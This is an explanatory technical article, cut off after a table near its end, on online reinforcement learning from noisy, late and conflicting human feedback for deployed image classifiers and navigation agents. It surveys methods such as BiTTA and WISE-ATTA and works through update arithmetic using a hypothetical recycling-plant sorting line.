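# Noisy, late and inconsistent human feedback in online reinforcement learning for perception systems

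## How people teach a perception system while it is running

A perception system is a model that turns sensor data, such as images, into predictions or actions. Examples include an image classifier that names the object in a photograph, a robot that steers by camera, and a navigation agent that follows written instructions through a building. Engineers usually train such a model once on a large collection of examples, then freeze its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and release it. Online reinforcement learning from human feedback continues the training after release. While the system is in use, people called raters judge some of its outputs. A program turns each judgement into a number called a reward and updates the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

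Perception systems need teaching while they run because conditions after release rarely stay as they were in training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes: a different sensor, a changed environment, a move to another domain, and slow drift over time. These changes can severely reduce accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) tested a frozen classifier on CIFAR10-C, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with artificial noise, blur, weather and other damage. The classifier named 91.5% of the images correctly when only the brightness had changed, 24.7% under one kind of noise, and 57.2% on average over fifteen kinds of damage. *Remember, Replay, Adapt* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that DUET, a navigation model, reached its goal in 71.75% of episodes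 in familiar buildings and 46.98% in unfamiliar ones.

In a hypothetical recycling plant, a camera above the sorting line sorts passing items into ten classes (steel, aluminium, glass, clear plastic and so on). It processes one batch of 64 items each minute, and workers judge three predictions per batch. In an hour they judge 180 of 3,840 predictions, a little under 5%, the same proportion Lee and colleagues allowed in their experiments. Then the plant replaces its lamps, or a drinks company changes its bottle, and the camera starts to make new mistakes.

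"Online" means that the workers' judgements change the model while it is running the line. An answer about the ten o'clock batch can change how the system labels items at five past ten. It would be ordinary retraining if the plant stored the answers and sent them to a laboratory that shipped a new model in the spring, and Niu and colleagues make the same distinction. The line does not have to stop and wait for an answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call feedback asynchronous when the system can carry on without it and the person does not have to be there all the time.

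Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model during use, on the data it is being used on. Much of it involves no people. Many methods train the model to be more confident in its own predictions. This takes few resources, but it can entrench a confident mistake, and nothing inside the model will reveal the error. A human rater supplies outside evidence, but this requires an interface, some waiting and the rater's working time.

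### From key presses to rewards

People were training software agents with live approval and disapproval well before anyone tried it on deployed vision models. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent act and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent learns to predict that person's response and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. When actions follow one another too fast for a person to single one out, TAMER spreads the credit over the last few. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. By the third game the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines, when most of the other methods had barely begun to learn. Some of those methods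 later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games, so human training made learning faster but did not lead to higher final scores. TAMER shows that ordinary people can do the teaching, but it is limited evidence about perception because neither agent had to interpret camera images.

Person re-identification is the task of finding a person shown in one picture among images from other cameras. *Human-In-The-Loop Person Re-Identification* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2016) uses an operator's clicks to train a vision model that ranks these images by similarity. The operator picks one image from the top 50 and marks it as either the right person or someone obviously different. The model updates at once and shows a re-ordered list, for at most three rounds per search. A confirmed match moves up sharply, while an obvious mismatch moves down more gently. Each update carries a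 penalty for moving far from the previous model, to preserve what the model learned earlier, and the next search starts from the updated model.

Five volunteers supplied the feedback. On one benchmark, with a gallery of 1,000 people and hand-designed image features, the system ranked the right person first in 60.2% of searches. POP, an earlier interactive method that started afresh for each search, did so in 44.0% with the same kind of feedback. The best conventional model, which was trained in advance on thousands of labelled images and received no help during the search, did so in 7.6%. The comparison with the conventional model favours the newer system, because its score comes after an operator has looked at the list being scored and may have clicked on the right person. POP is a fairer comparison, but the two methods differ in more than whether they retain what they learned from earlier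 searches, so the 16-point gap cannot all be attributed to accumulated feedback.

Wang and colleagues trained with a loss on the ranking rather than a reinforcement-learning reward, but vision work from 2025 and 2026 does use rewards. Lee and colleagues' BiTTA converts a right-or-wrong answer about a class name into a reward of +1 or −1. In navigation, *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FeedTTA that uses the success or failure of a whole route as the reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own method asks about a single step of the route instead. Ding and colleagues store judged routes and learn from them again later. Their method raises DUET's success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 46.98% to 69.84%, but only from 52.51% to 58.44% on the benchmark's separate test set.

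However, the BiTTA and single-step navigation experiments use simulated raters instead of people. In the BiTTA experiments, a program looks up the correct label. In the navigation experiments, a program checks whether the step brought the agent closer to its goal. Both programs answer immediately and make no mistakes unless the experimenter adds them.

### Predictions as actions, judgements as rewards

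In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its policy is the probability of its taking each possible action in a given state. Lee and colleagues apply these terms to a classifier by treating the input image as the state, the predicted class as the action, and the probabilities the model gives to the classes as the policy.

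Write x for the image, y for the predicted class, π(y | x) for the probability the model gives to that class, and R(x, y) for the reward. The aim is to choose the parameters θ so that J(θ), the average reward, is as high as possible. The direction in which to move them is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ and E for the average over images and over the outputs the model would produce for them. This is the REINFORCE gradient, after the family of algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It follows from one line of calculus. For a single image the average reward is the sum, over all classes, of π(y | x) times R(x, y). Only π depends on θ, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Substituting that turns the sum back into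 an average over the model's own outputs. Nobody has to differentiate the worker's judgement, which would be impossible, and nobody has to know what reward the other nine classes would have earned.

A reward of +1 moves the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to give the same output for that image, and a reward of −1 moves them the opposite way. Suppose the model gives an image of a crushed can a probability of 0.40 for aluminium, 0.35 for steel, and 0.25 for the other eight classes combined, and outputs "aluminium". If a step of size one acts directly on the ten scores from which the model computes its probabilities, a reward of +1 raises aluminium to about 0.60 and lowers steel to about 0.20. A reward of −1 lowers aluminium to about 0.23 and raises steel to about 0.51. Steel gains because it was the runner-up, although the worker never mentioned it, and it would gain just as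 much if it were also wrong. In a real network, the step changes parameters that all images share, so feedback on one item also shifts the predictions for others.

Williams wrote the rule in a slightly more general form: the change in each parameter is a learning rate, times the reward minus a baseline, times the gradient of the log-probability. The baseline is a reference level, for instance a running average of recent rewards, so that the model responds to results better or worse than usual. He proved that the average update points in a direction in which expected reward increases. The proof has conditions, and a sorting line strains most of them:

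- The model draws its output at random according to its probabilities. A deployed classifier normally gives its top-ranked class every time, so it never tries the alternatives.
- In the basic version, the reward depends only on the latest input and output. (Williams extended the rule to a single reward at the end of an episode.)
- The sources of inputs and rewards do not change over time. But a change in the inputs is the reason for adapting in the first place.

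The rule can still be useful, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will work on a live system, so its success there has to be measured.

### The loop in six steps

When the crushed can passes through the plant, the model computes ten probabilities and outputs "aluminium". A selection rule then picks three of the 64 predictions in the batch for people to judge. The log should record the rule as well as the predictions it picked, because if the rule favours doubtful images, the share of "correct" answers among the judged items will understate the accuracy of the line as a whole.

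Next, a worker sees the image with its proposed name and presses "correct" or "wrong". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats such an answer as a measurement that depends on the state of the person (knowledge, exhaustion), the interface and the model at that moment. When the trainer pressed nothing, TAMER made no update, because the trainer might be satisfied or might have looked away.

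The fourth step is to match the judgement to the output it concerns. This is easy if the screen shows one image and the answer carries that image's identifier. It is much harder if the worker presses a button as items go by on a belt. At 64 items a minute, a press two seconds late coincides with an item about two places after the one the worker meant. Metz and colleagues call aligning feedback with actions "a challenge in itself".

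A program then computes the reward, here +1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong". Before the next batch arrives, the system updates the model and checks it on an audit set, a collection of carefully labelled examples used only to test the live model.

| Step | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Predict | Image, predicted class, all ten probabilities, model version, time |
| Choose what to ask | Identifiers of the chosen outputs, selection rule, time of the request |
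| Collect the judgement | Rater, answer exactly as given, what the screen showed, time of the answer |
| Match it to its output | Identifier of the output, and whether the match rests on that identifier or on timing |
| Compute the reward | Reward, and the rule that produced it |
| Update and check | Judgements used, model version before and after, time, audit-set result |

It is easy to forget to log the original probability and the model version, which are hard to recover later. By the time an answer comes back, the current model may give "aluminium" a probability of 0.15, and without the log nobody can tell how likely that output was when the camera made it. The raw answer should also have its own entry, because the plant may later decide to trust one worker less and want to recompute old rewards.

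### Wrong, late and conflicting judgements

A worker glances at a steel can under a glaring lamp and confirms the label "aluminium". This is a wrong judgement, because there is a correct answer, which a magnet would reveal, and the worker gave the opposite one. For binary feedback, which only marks an output as right or wrong, the probability of such a reversal is called the flip rate. REINFORCE cannot detect the error and pushes the model towards the wrong label exactly as strongly as it would towards the right one. Williams's theorem allows for some randomness in rewards, but the update then increases the average reward that workers give, whether or not their judgements are correct, so if they regularly mistake steel for aluminium, the model learns to do the same.

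Suppose the worker correctly answers that the can is not aluminium, but does so at two in the afternoon, about an image from ten in the morning. If the plant updates the model after every batch, about 240 updates have happened in between. The answer is still true of that image and that prediction, but it is now a stale judgement, one that arrives after the model or the incoming data has changed. This labelling delay, the minutes to days between request and answer, differs from a reaction delay, which is the moment between an output and a person's live response. A reaction delay can also create errors. If a person correctly responds "wrong" but the system attaches that response to the next item on the belt, the log then contains a false verdict on that item.

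Feedback can also conflict when everyone has seen the item clearly and no one has slipped. A yoghurt pot in a cardboard sleeve comes past and the model labels it "plastic". One worker accepts the label because the pot is plastic, and another rejects it because the plant's buyer refuses plastic with card attached. The model receives +1 and −1 for the same output, and the two rewards cancel if they go into the same update with equal weight. More careful looking would not help, so the plant has to decide which rule it wants. If it treated the disagreement as a mistake and went with the majority, it could overrule the one worker who knew what the buyer would accept. Metz and colleagues note that some tasks may have no single true reward. A person can also conflict with their own earlier answers. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same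 action earns less approval later, although they had not tested this.

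## Choosing what to ask, about which outputs, and when

The workers at the recycling plant judge only three of every 64 predictions, so the kind of question, the choice of items and the timing all affect how much the model learns from an hour of their work. A worker could say whether the prediction "aluminium" is right, name the material, choose the better of two proposed names, or score the prediction from 0 to 10.

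Information theory measures an answer in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The model gave the crushed can a probability of 0.40 for aluminium, 0.35 for steel and 0.25 for the other eight classes together. If those probabilities are accurate and the eight classes share the 0.25 equally, naming the material gives 2.31 bits of information on average. This figure is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all ten are equal. Answering "is it aluminium?" gives 0.97 bits on average, because a "no" still leaves nine candidates, with steel at 58%. If the model were 95% sure of aluminium and that confidence were accurate, the same question would give only 0.29 bits.

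### What each kind of question costs

In *Breaking the Interactive Bottleneck in Multi-Class Classification*, Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2010) timed 20 people as they named the objects in photographs and, separately, answered yes-or-no questions. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to judge a robot, half of them using "good" or "bad" and half using scores. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports times for five people who chose between artworks.

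| Question | Most that one answer can tell | Time | Error or inconsistency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no? | 1 bit | 1.6 s with 50 classes, 1.7 s with 100 | 0.8% wrong in both cases | Joshi and colleagues |
| Which class? | 5.6 bits with 50 classes, 3.3 with ten | 11.7 s with 50 classes, 28.8 s with 100 | 12.7% and 14.3% wrong | Joshi and colleagues |
| Which of two? | 1 bit | 13.9 s for abstract art, 7.5 s for representational art | No right answer to check against | *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* |
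| Good or bad? | 1 bit | 29 min 22 s for a whole session | 23.7% of answers changed on a second viewing | Yu and colleagues |
| What score, 0 to 10? | 3.5 bits, about the rater's opinion | 29 min 56 s for a whole session | 74.8% changed, 22.3% by more than two points | Yu and colleagues |

The 0.8% error rate is a poor guide to the flip rate on a sorting line. Lee and colleagues cite the 50-class figures as support for asking people whether a model's prediction is right, but the yes-or-no question in the original experiment was whether two photographs showed the same kind of object. A person can match two cans without knowing what either is made of, but a worker judging the label "aluminium" has to know what aluminium looks like, and may be swayed by seeing the model's answer. The error rate for matching also depends on how many of the pairs match, because "no" is usually right when few do.

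A full label is sometimes a better use of time than a yes-or-no question. If all 50 classes are equally likely and nobody makes mistakes, a full label supplies 0.48 bits a second. A yes-or-no answer supplies up to 0.63, but only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the second photograph came from a class picked at random, "yes" would be right one time in 50, and the rate would drop to 0.09 bits a second. Joshi and colleagues therefore show an example from the class the model ranks first, then the second, and so on until the person sees a match. For the crushed can, this would take about 2.7 questions on average. In their tests on three datasets, combining this procedure with a careful choice of images gave higher accuracy than full labels for the same human time. The gain was largest on the dataset with 101 classes.

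A plant with ten classes has less to gain from yes-or-no questions, because it could give each worker ten buttons, and finding the right one should take far less than 11.7 seconds. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the label is right and show the buttons only if the worker answers "wrong".

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that choosing between two outputs is popular because researchers assume people find it easier than scoring. The evidence that it is easier is mixed. The five people who judged art took 25 to 29 seconds to score a work directly, two to four times as long as they took to choose between works. But in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds for either task, partly because a comparison had twice as much to read. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judging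 paintings agreed more when they chose between pairs than when they gave scores, in at least 14 of 15 groups of judgements. They were judging quality, so more agreement does not mean fewer errors.

A comparison also shows only which output is better, and its usefulness depends heavily on which outputs are paired, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out. If a worker has to choose between "steel" and "glass" for an aluminium can, neither answer is right. Comparisons make more sense for outputs that can be better or worse, such as two routes through a building.

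### Ninety people judge a robot

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a robot arm moved step by step towards a green button and tried to press it. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one step. The second hundred clips were the same as the first, but nobody told the workers.

Those who answered "good" or "bad" gave the same clip the same answer 76.3% of the time. If every change were an independent slip from a fixed right answer, this would imply a flip rate of about 14%. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The last figure is about level with the binary one. (Pure chance would produce 50% agreement between random binary answers, and about 40% agreement within two points between random scores.)

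Some of the inconsistency came from workers changing their standards. Between the two halves, the average answer moved noticeably for 74 of the 90 workers (by more than half a point, for those who gave scores), and it rose for 48 of them. After correction for the number of tests, a typical worker's answers also differed significantly from those of 58% of the other workers in the binary group and 84% in the scoring group.

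Scores need processing before they can serve as rewards, because a 7 from a generous worker may mean less than a 5 from a strict one. Yu and colleagues wrote a program called STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group as they arrive:

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average.
2. It puts each later score in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other.
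3. It gives the score a weight. A score on the far side of its group's average, away from the other group, counts for more. A score on the near side counts for less.
4. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest "good" score to the bad group and the highest "bad" score to the good group.

The reward is then +1 or −1 times the weight.

To test this, the researchers trained a separate controller with TAMER on each worker's recorded answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. Total reward per run could range from −50 to 14. Controllers trained on STEADY's output earned 4.22 points more on average than those trained on binary "good" or "bad" answers. When the researchers only subtracted five from each score, the controllers earned about 0.9 points less than those trained on binary answers. Splitting the scores into good and bad at the midpoint did about as badly.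 So the extra detail in a scale helped only after the program had adjusted for each person's habits.

However, the task was easy, and the workers watched recordings, so they never saw the robot respond to their feedback. The result is also weak evidence about classifiers. Unlike a step towards a button, which can be more or less good, a label such as "aluminium" is either right or wrong, so a score of 7 would mostly record how sure the worker was.

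### Which outputs to ask about

An obvious choice is to ask about the outputs with the lowest confidence. Lee and colleagues run each image through the network four times with different parts switched off at random, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and average the probabilities. They ask about the three images in each batch whose predicted class has the lowest average. On CIFAR10-C, this worked better than random choice and three other measures of uncertainty. On larger datasets, such as ImageNet-C, most predictions were already low-confidence and wrong, and random choice was good enough.

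When a worker only says whether the model's label is right, the most uncertain image is often a poor choice. The answer is most informative when the model's top class has a probability near 0.5. Suppose a blurred image leaves the model with a probability of 0.10 for each of the ten classes. Its full label would provide 3.3 bits, more than that of any other image. But the worker will probably answer "wrong" to whichever class the model proposes, so the yes-or-no answer provides only 0.47 bits on average.

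Even a full label may do little for an image unlike anything the model handles well, because a live system often makes just one small update per batch. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) argues for asking about images on the border between the old data and the new, where one update is more likely to be enough. Its method, EATTA, finds them by perturbing the data slightly and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. It also favours classes that have not come up in recent questions.

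Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, look instead for predictions that are still changing. Next to the live model they keep an anchor, a slow-moving average of its parameters. After each batch the new anchor is 90% old anchor and 10% live model. The drift of an image is the distance between the probabilities from the live model, p, and those from the anchor, p̄:

d = ‖p − p̄‖

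Suppose the anchor model assigns the crushed can probabilities of 0.60 for aluminium and 0.20 for steel, while the live model assigns 0.40 and 0.35. The drift is about 0.25. For the blurred item, both models assign 0.10 to every class, so the drift is zero even though the entropy is at its maximum. The system would therefore request human feedback on the can.

Huzaifa and colleagues saw this pattern on ImageNet-R, a benchmark of cartoons, sculptures and other depictions of objects. The images with the highest entropy had almost no drift, and asking about them gave worse results than asking about either EATTA's border images or the images with the most drift. On ImageNet-C, with one full label per batch and fifteen kinds of image damage in a continuous run, drift selection had an error rate of 53.3%, compared with 54.6% for EATTA. All these experiments used a simulated rater.

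Another approach, conformal prediction, uses a small set of labelled images, the calibration set, to work out which labels are plausible for each new image. Suppose that, for 90% of the calibration images, the model gave the right label a probability of at least 0.05. For a new image, the plausible labels are then those with a probability of at least 0.05. The crushed can gets two labels, aluminium and steel, and the blurred item gets all ten. If the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the plausible labels will include the right one about 90% of the time.

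The guarantee no longer holds after a change of lamps. *CPATTA* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tries to restore it by checking how often the plausible set contains the live model's own prediction, and adjusting the threshold to keep that share near its target. This is circular, because a confidently wrong model would pass the check. The researchers later compared this estimate with how often the set contained the correct label, and found correlations above 0.98 on two datasets. That is reassuring, although correlated quantities can still differ. They also replace the simple count of plausible labels, which they found too coarse, with a score for how firmly the top few labels belong in the set. The images with the lowest scores go to the rater, again simulated with the dataset's labels.

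On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the model had got 66% to 67% of the images CPATTA asked about wrong, compared with 54% for EATTA. Only about a quarter of all predictions were wrong, so CPATTA found errors far more often than random choice would have. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, CPATTA's figure was 90% to 91%, but the model was wrong about 65% of the time on that benchmark. With the same number of labels, CPATTA reached 75.3% accuracy on PACS, compared with 68.2% for random choice. The gap was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where CPATTA reached 34.8% and random choice 32.0%.

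Shi and colleagues treat a question as wasted if the model was already right. That makes sense for full labels, but not for yes-or-no questions, where "correct" identifies the class and "wrong" does not. A plant that uses binary feedback should not aim to ask only about mistakes. (In navigation, the choice is which step of a route to ask about, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues have a separate rule for that.)

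### When to ask

A judgement comes too late to help with the output it concerns. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) formally requires the model to give its prediction before it can request a label, and allows the label to affect only images that arrive after the label comes back. A question is therefore more useful when many similar images are still to come, which is a reason to ask more just after conditions change. CPATTA uses a detector to ask more questions when the data shift. Without the detector, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.5% on PACS, but only from 65.0% to 64.6% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections.

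Some systems receive one image at a time and must decide immediately whether to ask a person about it. *TAPS* (Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Bhanja, 2025) keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the entropy and asks when a new image's entropy is far enough above the mean. The threshold is normally meant to select the most uncertain 5% of images, or the top 2.5% if the system has been asking too often.

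WISE-ATTA, by contrast, requests a label when the model is unusually sure of the batch as a whole, and then picks the image with the most drift. Huzaifa and colleagues reason that one correction is more dependable when the model is already roughly right about the surrounding images. To measure how sure the model is, they count the images in the batch with an entropy below a fixed threshold. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, an image passes if its top class has a probability above about 0.8. Using average entropy instead of this count raised the error rate by 0.8 points on average.

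The rule compares each count with those of the last 250 batches. Let r be the share of batches in which the plant can afford to ask, t the number of the current batch and u the number of questions asked so far. Then

budget debt = r·t − u

effective rate = r + debt / 50

The system asks for feedback when the count is in the top share of recent counts, where the effective rate sets that share. The threshold loosens when the system has asked too rarely, which makes the debt positive, and tightens when it has asked too often. Once the debt exceeds 1, the system asks regardless of the count.

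Suppose the plant can ask only one question in every second batch, and has asked 100 in the first 200 batches. For simplicity, the threshold stays at 40 confident items throughout. The plant installs the new lamps just before batch 203.

| Batch | Confident items (of 64) | Questions so far | Debt | Effective rate | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 44 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 202 | 42 | 101 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
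| 203 | 31 | 102 | −0.5 | 0.49 | No |
| 204 | 28 | 102 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 205 | 29 | 102 | 0.5 | 0.51 | No |
| 206 | 27 | 102 | 1.0 | 0.52 | No |
| 207 | 30 | 102 | 1.5 | Not used | Yes, forced |

With these settings the effective rate cannot rise above 0.52, because the forced question comes first. It can fall much further, and would be 0.30 if the system were ten questions ahead of its budget. The rule therefore gives the system much more room to ask questions early than to save them for later.

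In the example, four batches pass without a question just after the lamps change, when the model most needs feedback. Forced questions then come every second batch until enough low counts have entered the history, which covers more than four hours at one batch a minute. Huzaifa and colleagues found that their system asked most often early in a run, and they attributed this to labels being more valuable after a shift. But those runs contained one kind of image from the start, so the history held no counts from before the change. A plant could avoid the problem by clearing the history whenever a detector like CPATTA's signals a shift.

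The rule still did better than even spacing when conditions changed during a run. In the continuous ImageNet-C test, each kind of damage lasted about 780 batches. With an average of half a label per batch, the error rate was 54.2% with the rule and 54.9% with even spacing. Resetting the model before each kind of damage lowered these rates to 52.3% and 53.8%. On three other benchmarks, a vision transformer (a common type of image model) had an average error rate of 57.6% with the rule and 58.5% with even spacing. EATTA, with a label in every batch, reached 58.0%, so better choices slightly more than offset having half as many labels.

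Timing matters more when labels are scarcer. With one label every five batches, the average error rate across two benchmarks and two models was 55.7% with the rule and 58.0% with even spacing. Much of the benefit comes from having any labels. On a benchmark of sketches, adding one label every five batches cut the transformer's error rate from 66.8% to 59.1%. With three labels every five batches, the transformer did nearly as well as with a label in every batch. The simulated rater in these tests was always right and answered at once. The same researchers found that errors rose steeply in some cases when labels arrived many batches late.

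### When people find the same inputs hard

Most of these rules select images that are hard for the model, and some of those are hard for people too. If glare hides the surface of a steel can in an image, a worker looking at that image can't see the surface either. Suppose the model assigns a 0.5 probability that its label for an image with glare is correct, and workers misjudge such images 30% of the time. A worker's yes-or-no answer about the label then provides 0.12 bits of information. For a clearer image with a probability of 0.8 and a worker error rate of 2%, the answer provides 0.60 bits, five times as much, even though the model was already more certain of its label.

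How often people can recognise images that a model struggles with depends on why the model struggles. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that people still recognise but models usually get wrong, so human answers are useful for images like these. Blur and heavy noise are more likely to make an image hard for both people and models.

Joshi and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less damage on the images their system selects than on typical examples, because the selected images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where a wrong label moves the boundary only a little. They tested this on handwritten digits by giving random training images the wrong label. With 10% of labels wrong, their selection method still beat random selection with perfect labels, and with 20% wrong it did about as well. But the errors in that test fell on easy and hard images alike. If people make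 most of their mistakes on the images the system selects, the share of wrong answers in training will be higher than their overall error rate suggests. The plant can check for this by having workers also judge some randomly chosen items, then comparing both sets of answers with a careful inspection of the items.

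## Turning a right-or-wrong answer into a model update

After a worker presses "correct" or "wrong", a program has to use that answer to update the model's parameters. BiTTA (Lee et al., ICML 2025) does this with the REINFORCE gradient. It also rewards the model for some predictions that nobody has judged, and most of its learning depends on these predictions.

### What BiTTA does with each batch

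1. The network classifies the 64 images once in the ordinary way and four times with Monte Carlo dropout (at a rate of 30% in the smaller experiments). The average of the four dropout passes is the policy, π.
2. The three images whose predicted class has the lowest average probability go to the rater.
3. "Right" earns a reward of +1 and "wrong" earns −1. The image and its predicted class go into one of two memories, one for right predictions and one for wrong ones. Each memory holds up to 64 entries and drops the oldest when it is full.
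4. The program checks the other 61 images for agreement. If the ordinary pass and the dropout average favour the same class, that class earns a reward of +1. If they disagree, the reward is 0.
5. The model makes three updates in a row, each using everything in both memories and the agreeing images from the current batch.

Averaging over dropout brings the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. On CIFAR10-C, the typical gap between the two was 0.062 with the dropout average and 0.100 with a single ordinary pass. Removing dropout lowered accuracy by 2.56 points. Lee and colleagues give images whose predictions disagree a reward of 0 instead of −1 because accuracy on those images fluctuated, so disagreement was not a reliable sign of a mistake.

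Write C for the memory of right predictions, I for the memory of wrong ones and A for the agreeing images. The model adjusts its parameters to make this loss smaller:

L = α · avg_C[ −log π(y | x) ] + α · avg_I[ +log π(y | x) ] + β · avg_A[ −log π(y | x) ]

Here y is the class the model predicted for image x, and "avg" is the average over the entries in that group. The first term raises the probability of labels the rater confirmed, and the second lowers the probability of labels the rater rejected. The third term is self-training, which raises the probability of the model's own predictions wherever the two forms of prediction agree.

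Because each term is an average, a memory with two entries has as much influence as one with forty. If the rater has confirmed two predictions and rejected forty, each confirmation counts twenty times as much as each rejection. This keeps a run of "wrong" answers from outweighing the few "right" ones, but one mistaken confirmation early on can have a large effect.

The weights α and β set the balance between feedback and self-training, but Lee and colleagues give two different values for α. They set both weights to 1 "in all experiments" where they define the objective, but their list of settings gives α as 2 and β as 1, also for all experiments. Their appendix does not give α. With plain gradient descent, doubling α is the same as halving β and doubling the learning rate. Accuracy changed little when they held α at 1 and varied β, so the discrepancy probably does not affect their conclusions.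 It would still be worth trying both values of α when repeating the work.

### How much the judgements add

The main experiment used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on undamaged photographs. It was then given 150,000 damaged ones, one kind of damage at a time, with all fifteen kinds at the highest severity. The simulated rater answered about 7,000 questions. All figures are for CIFAR10-C.

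| What changes during use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.23% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 78.42% |
| BiTTA with feedback alone | 58.90% |
| BiTTA with self-training alone | 82.64% |
| BiTTA with both | 87.20% |

Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages collected during training, and these averages are wrong for damaged images. The method in the second row recomputes them from the incoming batch, without human feedback or rewards. This accounts for 21 of the 30 points between the frozen model and BiTTA, which also recomputes the averages, though slightly differently.

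Adding the judgements to self-training raised accuracy by 4.56 points and removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. Over the whole run, that is about 6,800 more correct predictions, or roughly one per question. Correcting the judged images by hand would have gained fewer than one per question, because some of those predictions were already right. Learning from the answers therefore did at least as well as manual correction in this run, and the improved model remains in use afterwards.

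Feedback alone did barely better than no adaptation. In BiTTA's published algorithm, the normalisation update comes before either kind of reward. If Lee and colleagues kept that update in the feedback-only test, then learning from the answers made the model about 20 points worse than leaving its parameters unchanged. The three images that receive feedback in each batch are the hardest for the model, and the loss has no other term to preserve its performance on the other 61.

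The paper's main reported improvement, 13.3 points, is an average over competing methods, some of which collapsed on certain benchmarks. The strongest competitor on CIFAR10-C, DeYO, reached 84.41% with the same number of judgements, 2.8 points below BiTTA. SAR, which increases the model's confidence in predictions that look reliable, reached 83.78%.

BiTTA also remained accurate (86.91%) when images of the same class arrived in clumps, as they might on a sorting line. Accuracy fell to 70.17% when it processed one image at a time instead of 64. In a separate timing test, each batch took 4.2 seconds, which is about four times as long as simpler methods took but would be fast enough for a plant that processes one batch a minute.

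### One update by hand

Suppose the recycling plant has only three classes, and the model gives an item probabilities of 0.5 for aluminium, 0.4 for steel and 0.1 for glass. It outputs "aluminium". The network computes these probabilities from three scores, called logits: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The log-probability of aluminium is therefore its own score minus the log of that total. Differentiating this gives the push on each score, which *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives in full for language models:

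- The judged class gets R · (1 − p), where R is the reward and p is the class's probability.
- Every other class gets −R · q, where q is that class's own probability.

With a step size of one, "right" adds 0.5 to the score for aluminium, so its share becomes 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.824. Steel's share becomes 0.4 × e^−0.4 = 0.268, and glass's becomes 0.1 × e^−0.1 = 0.090. Dividing each by the total, 1.183, gives the new probabilities. The last two rows of the table show an ordinary supervised update when a worker says the material is glass.

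| | Aluminium | Steel | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Push from "right" | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Probability after "right" | 0.697 | 0.227 | 0.076 |
| Push from "wrong" | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Probability after "wrong" | 0.300 | 0.591 | 0.109 |
| Push from the full label "glass" | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Probability after "glass" | 0.371 | 0.328 | 0.301 |

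If the item is glass, the answer "wrong" raises the probability of glass by less than one percentage point and the probability of steel by 19 points. The full label raises the probability of glass by 20 points.

The update also raises the odds of steel against glass to 5.4 to 1, which the answer does not support. Someone who trusted both the original probabilities and the worker would rule out aluminium and leave those odds at 4 to 1. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) calls this the squeeze effect, in which the most probable alternative receives the largest increase in its score when an update makes an output less likely.

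(BiTTA's own update is slightly more complicated because π is an average of four dropout passes. Passes that gave the judged class a higher probability have more influence on the gradient.)

### Why "wrong" teaches less than "right"

"Right" gives the model the true label, while "wrong" removes only one candidate, so the gap between them widens as the number of classes grows. If all the classes are equally likely beforehand, the information in each answer is:

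| Classes | "Right" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits |

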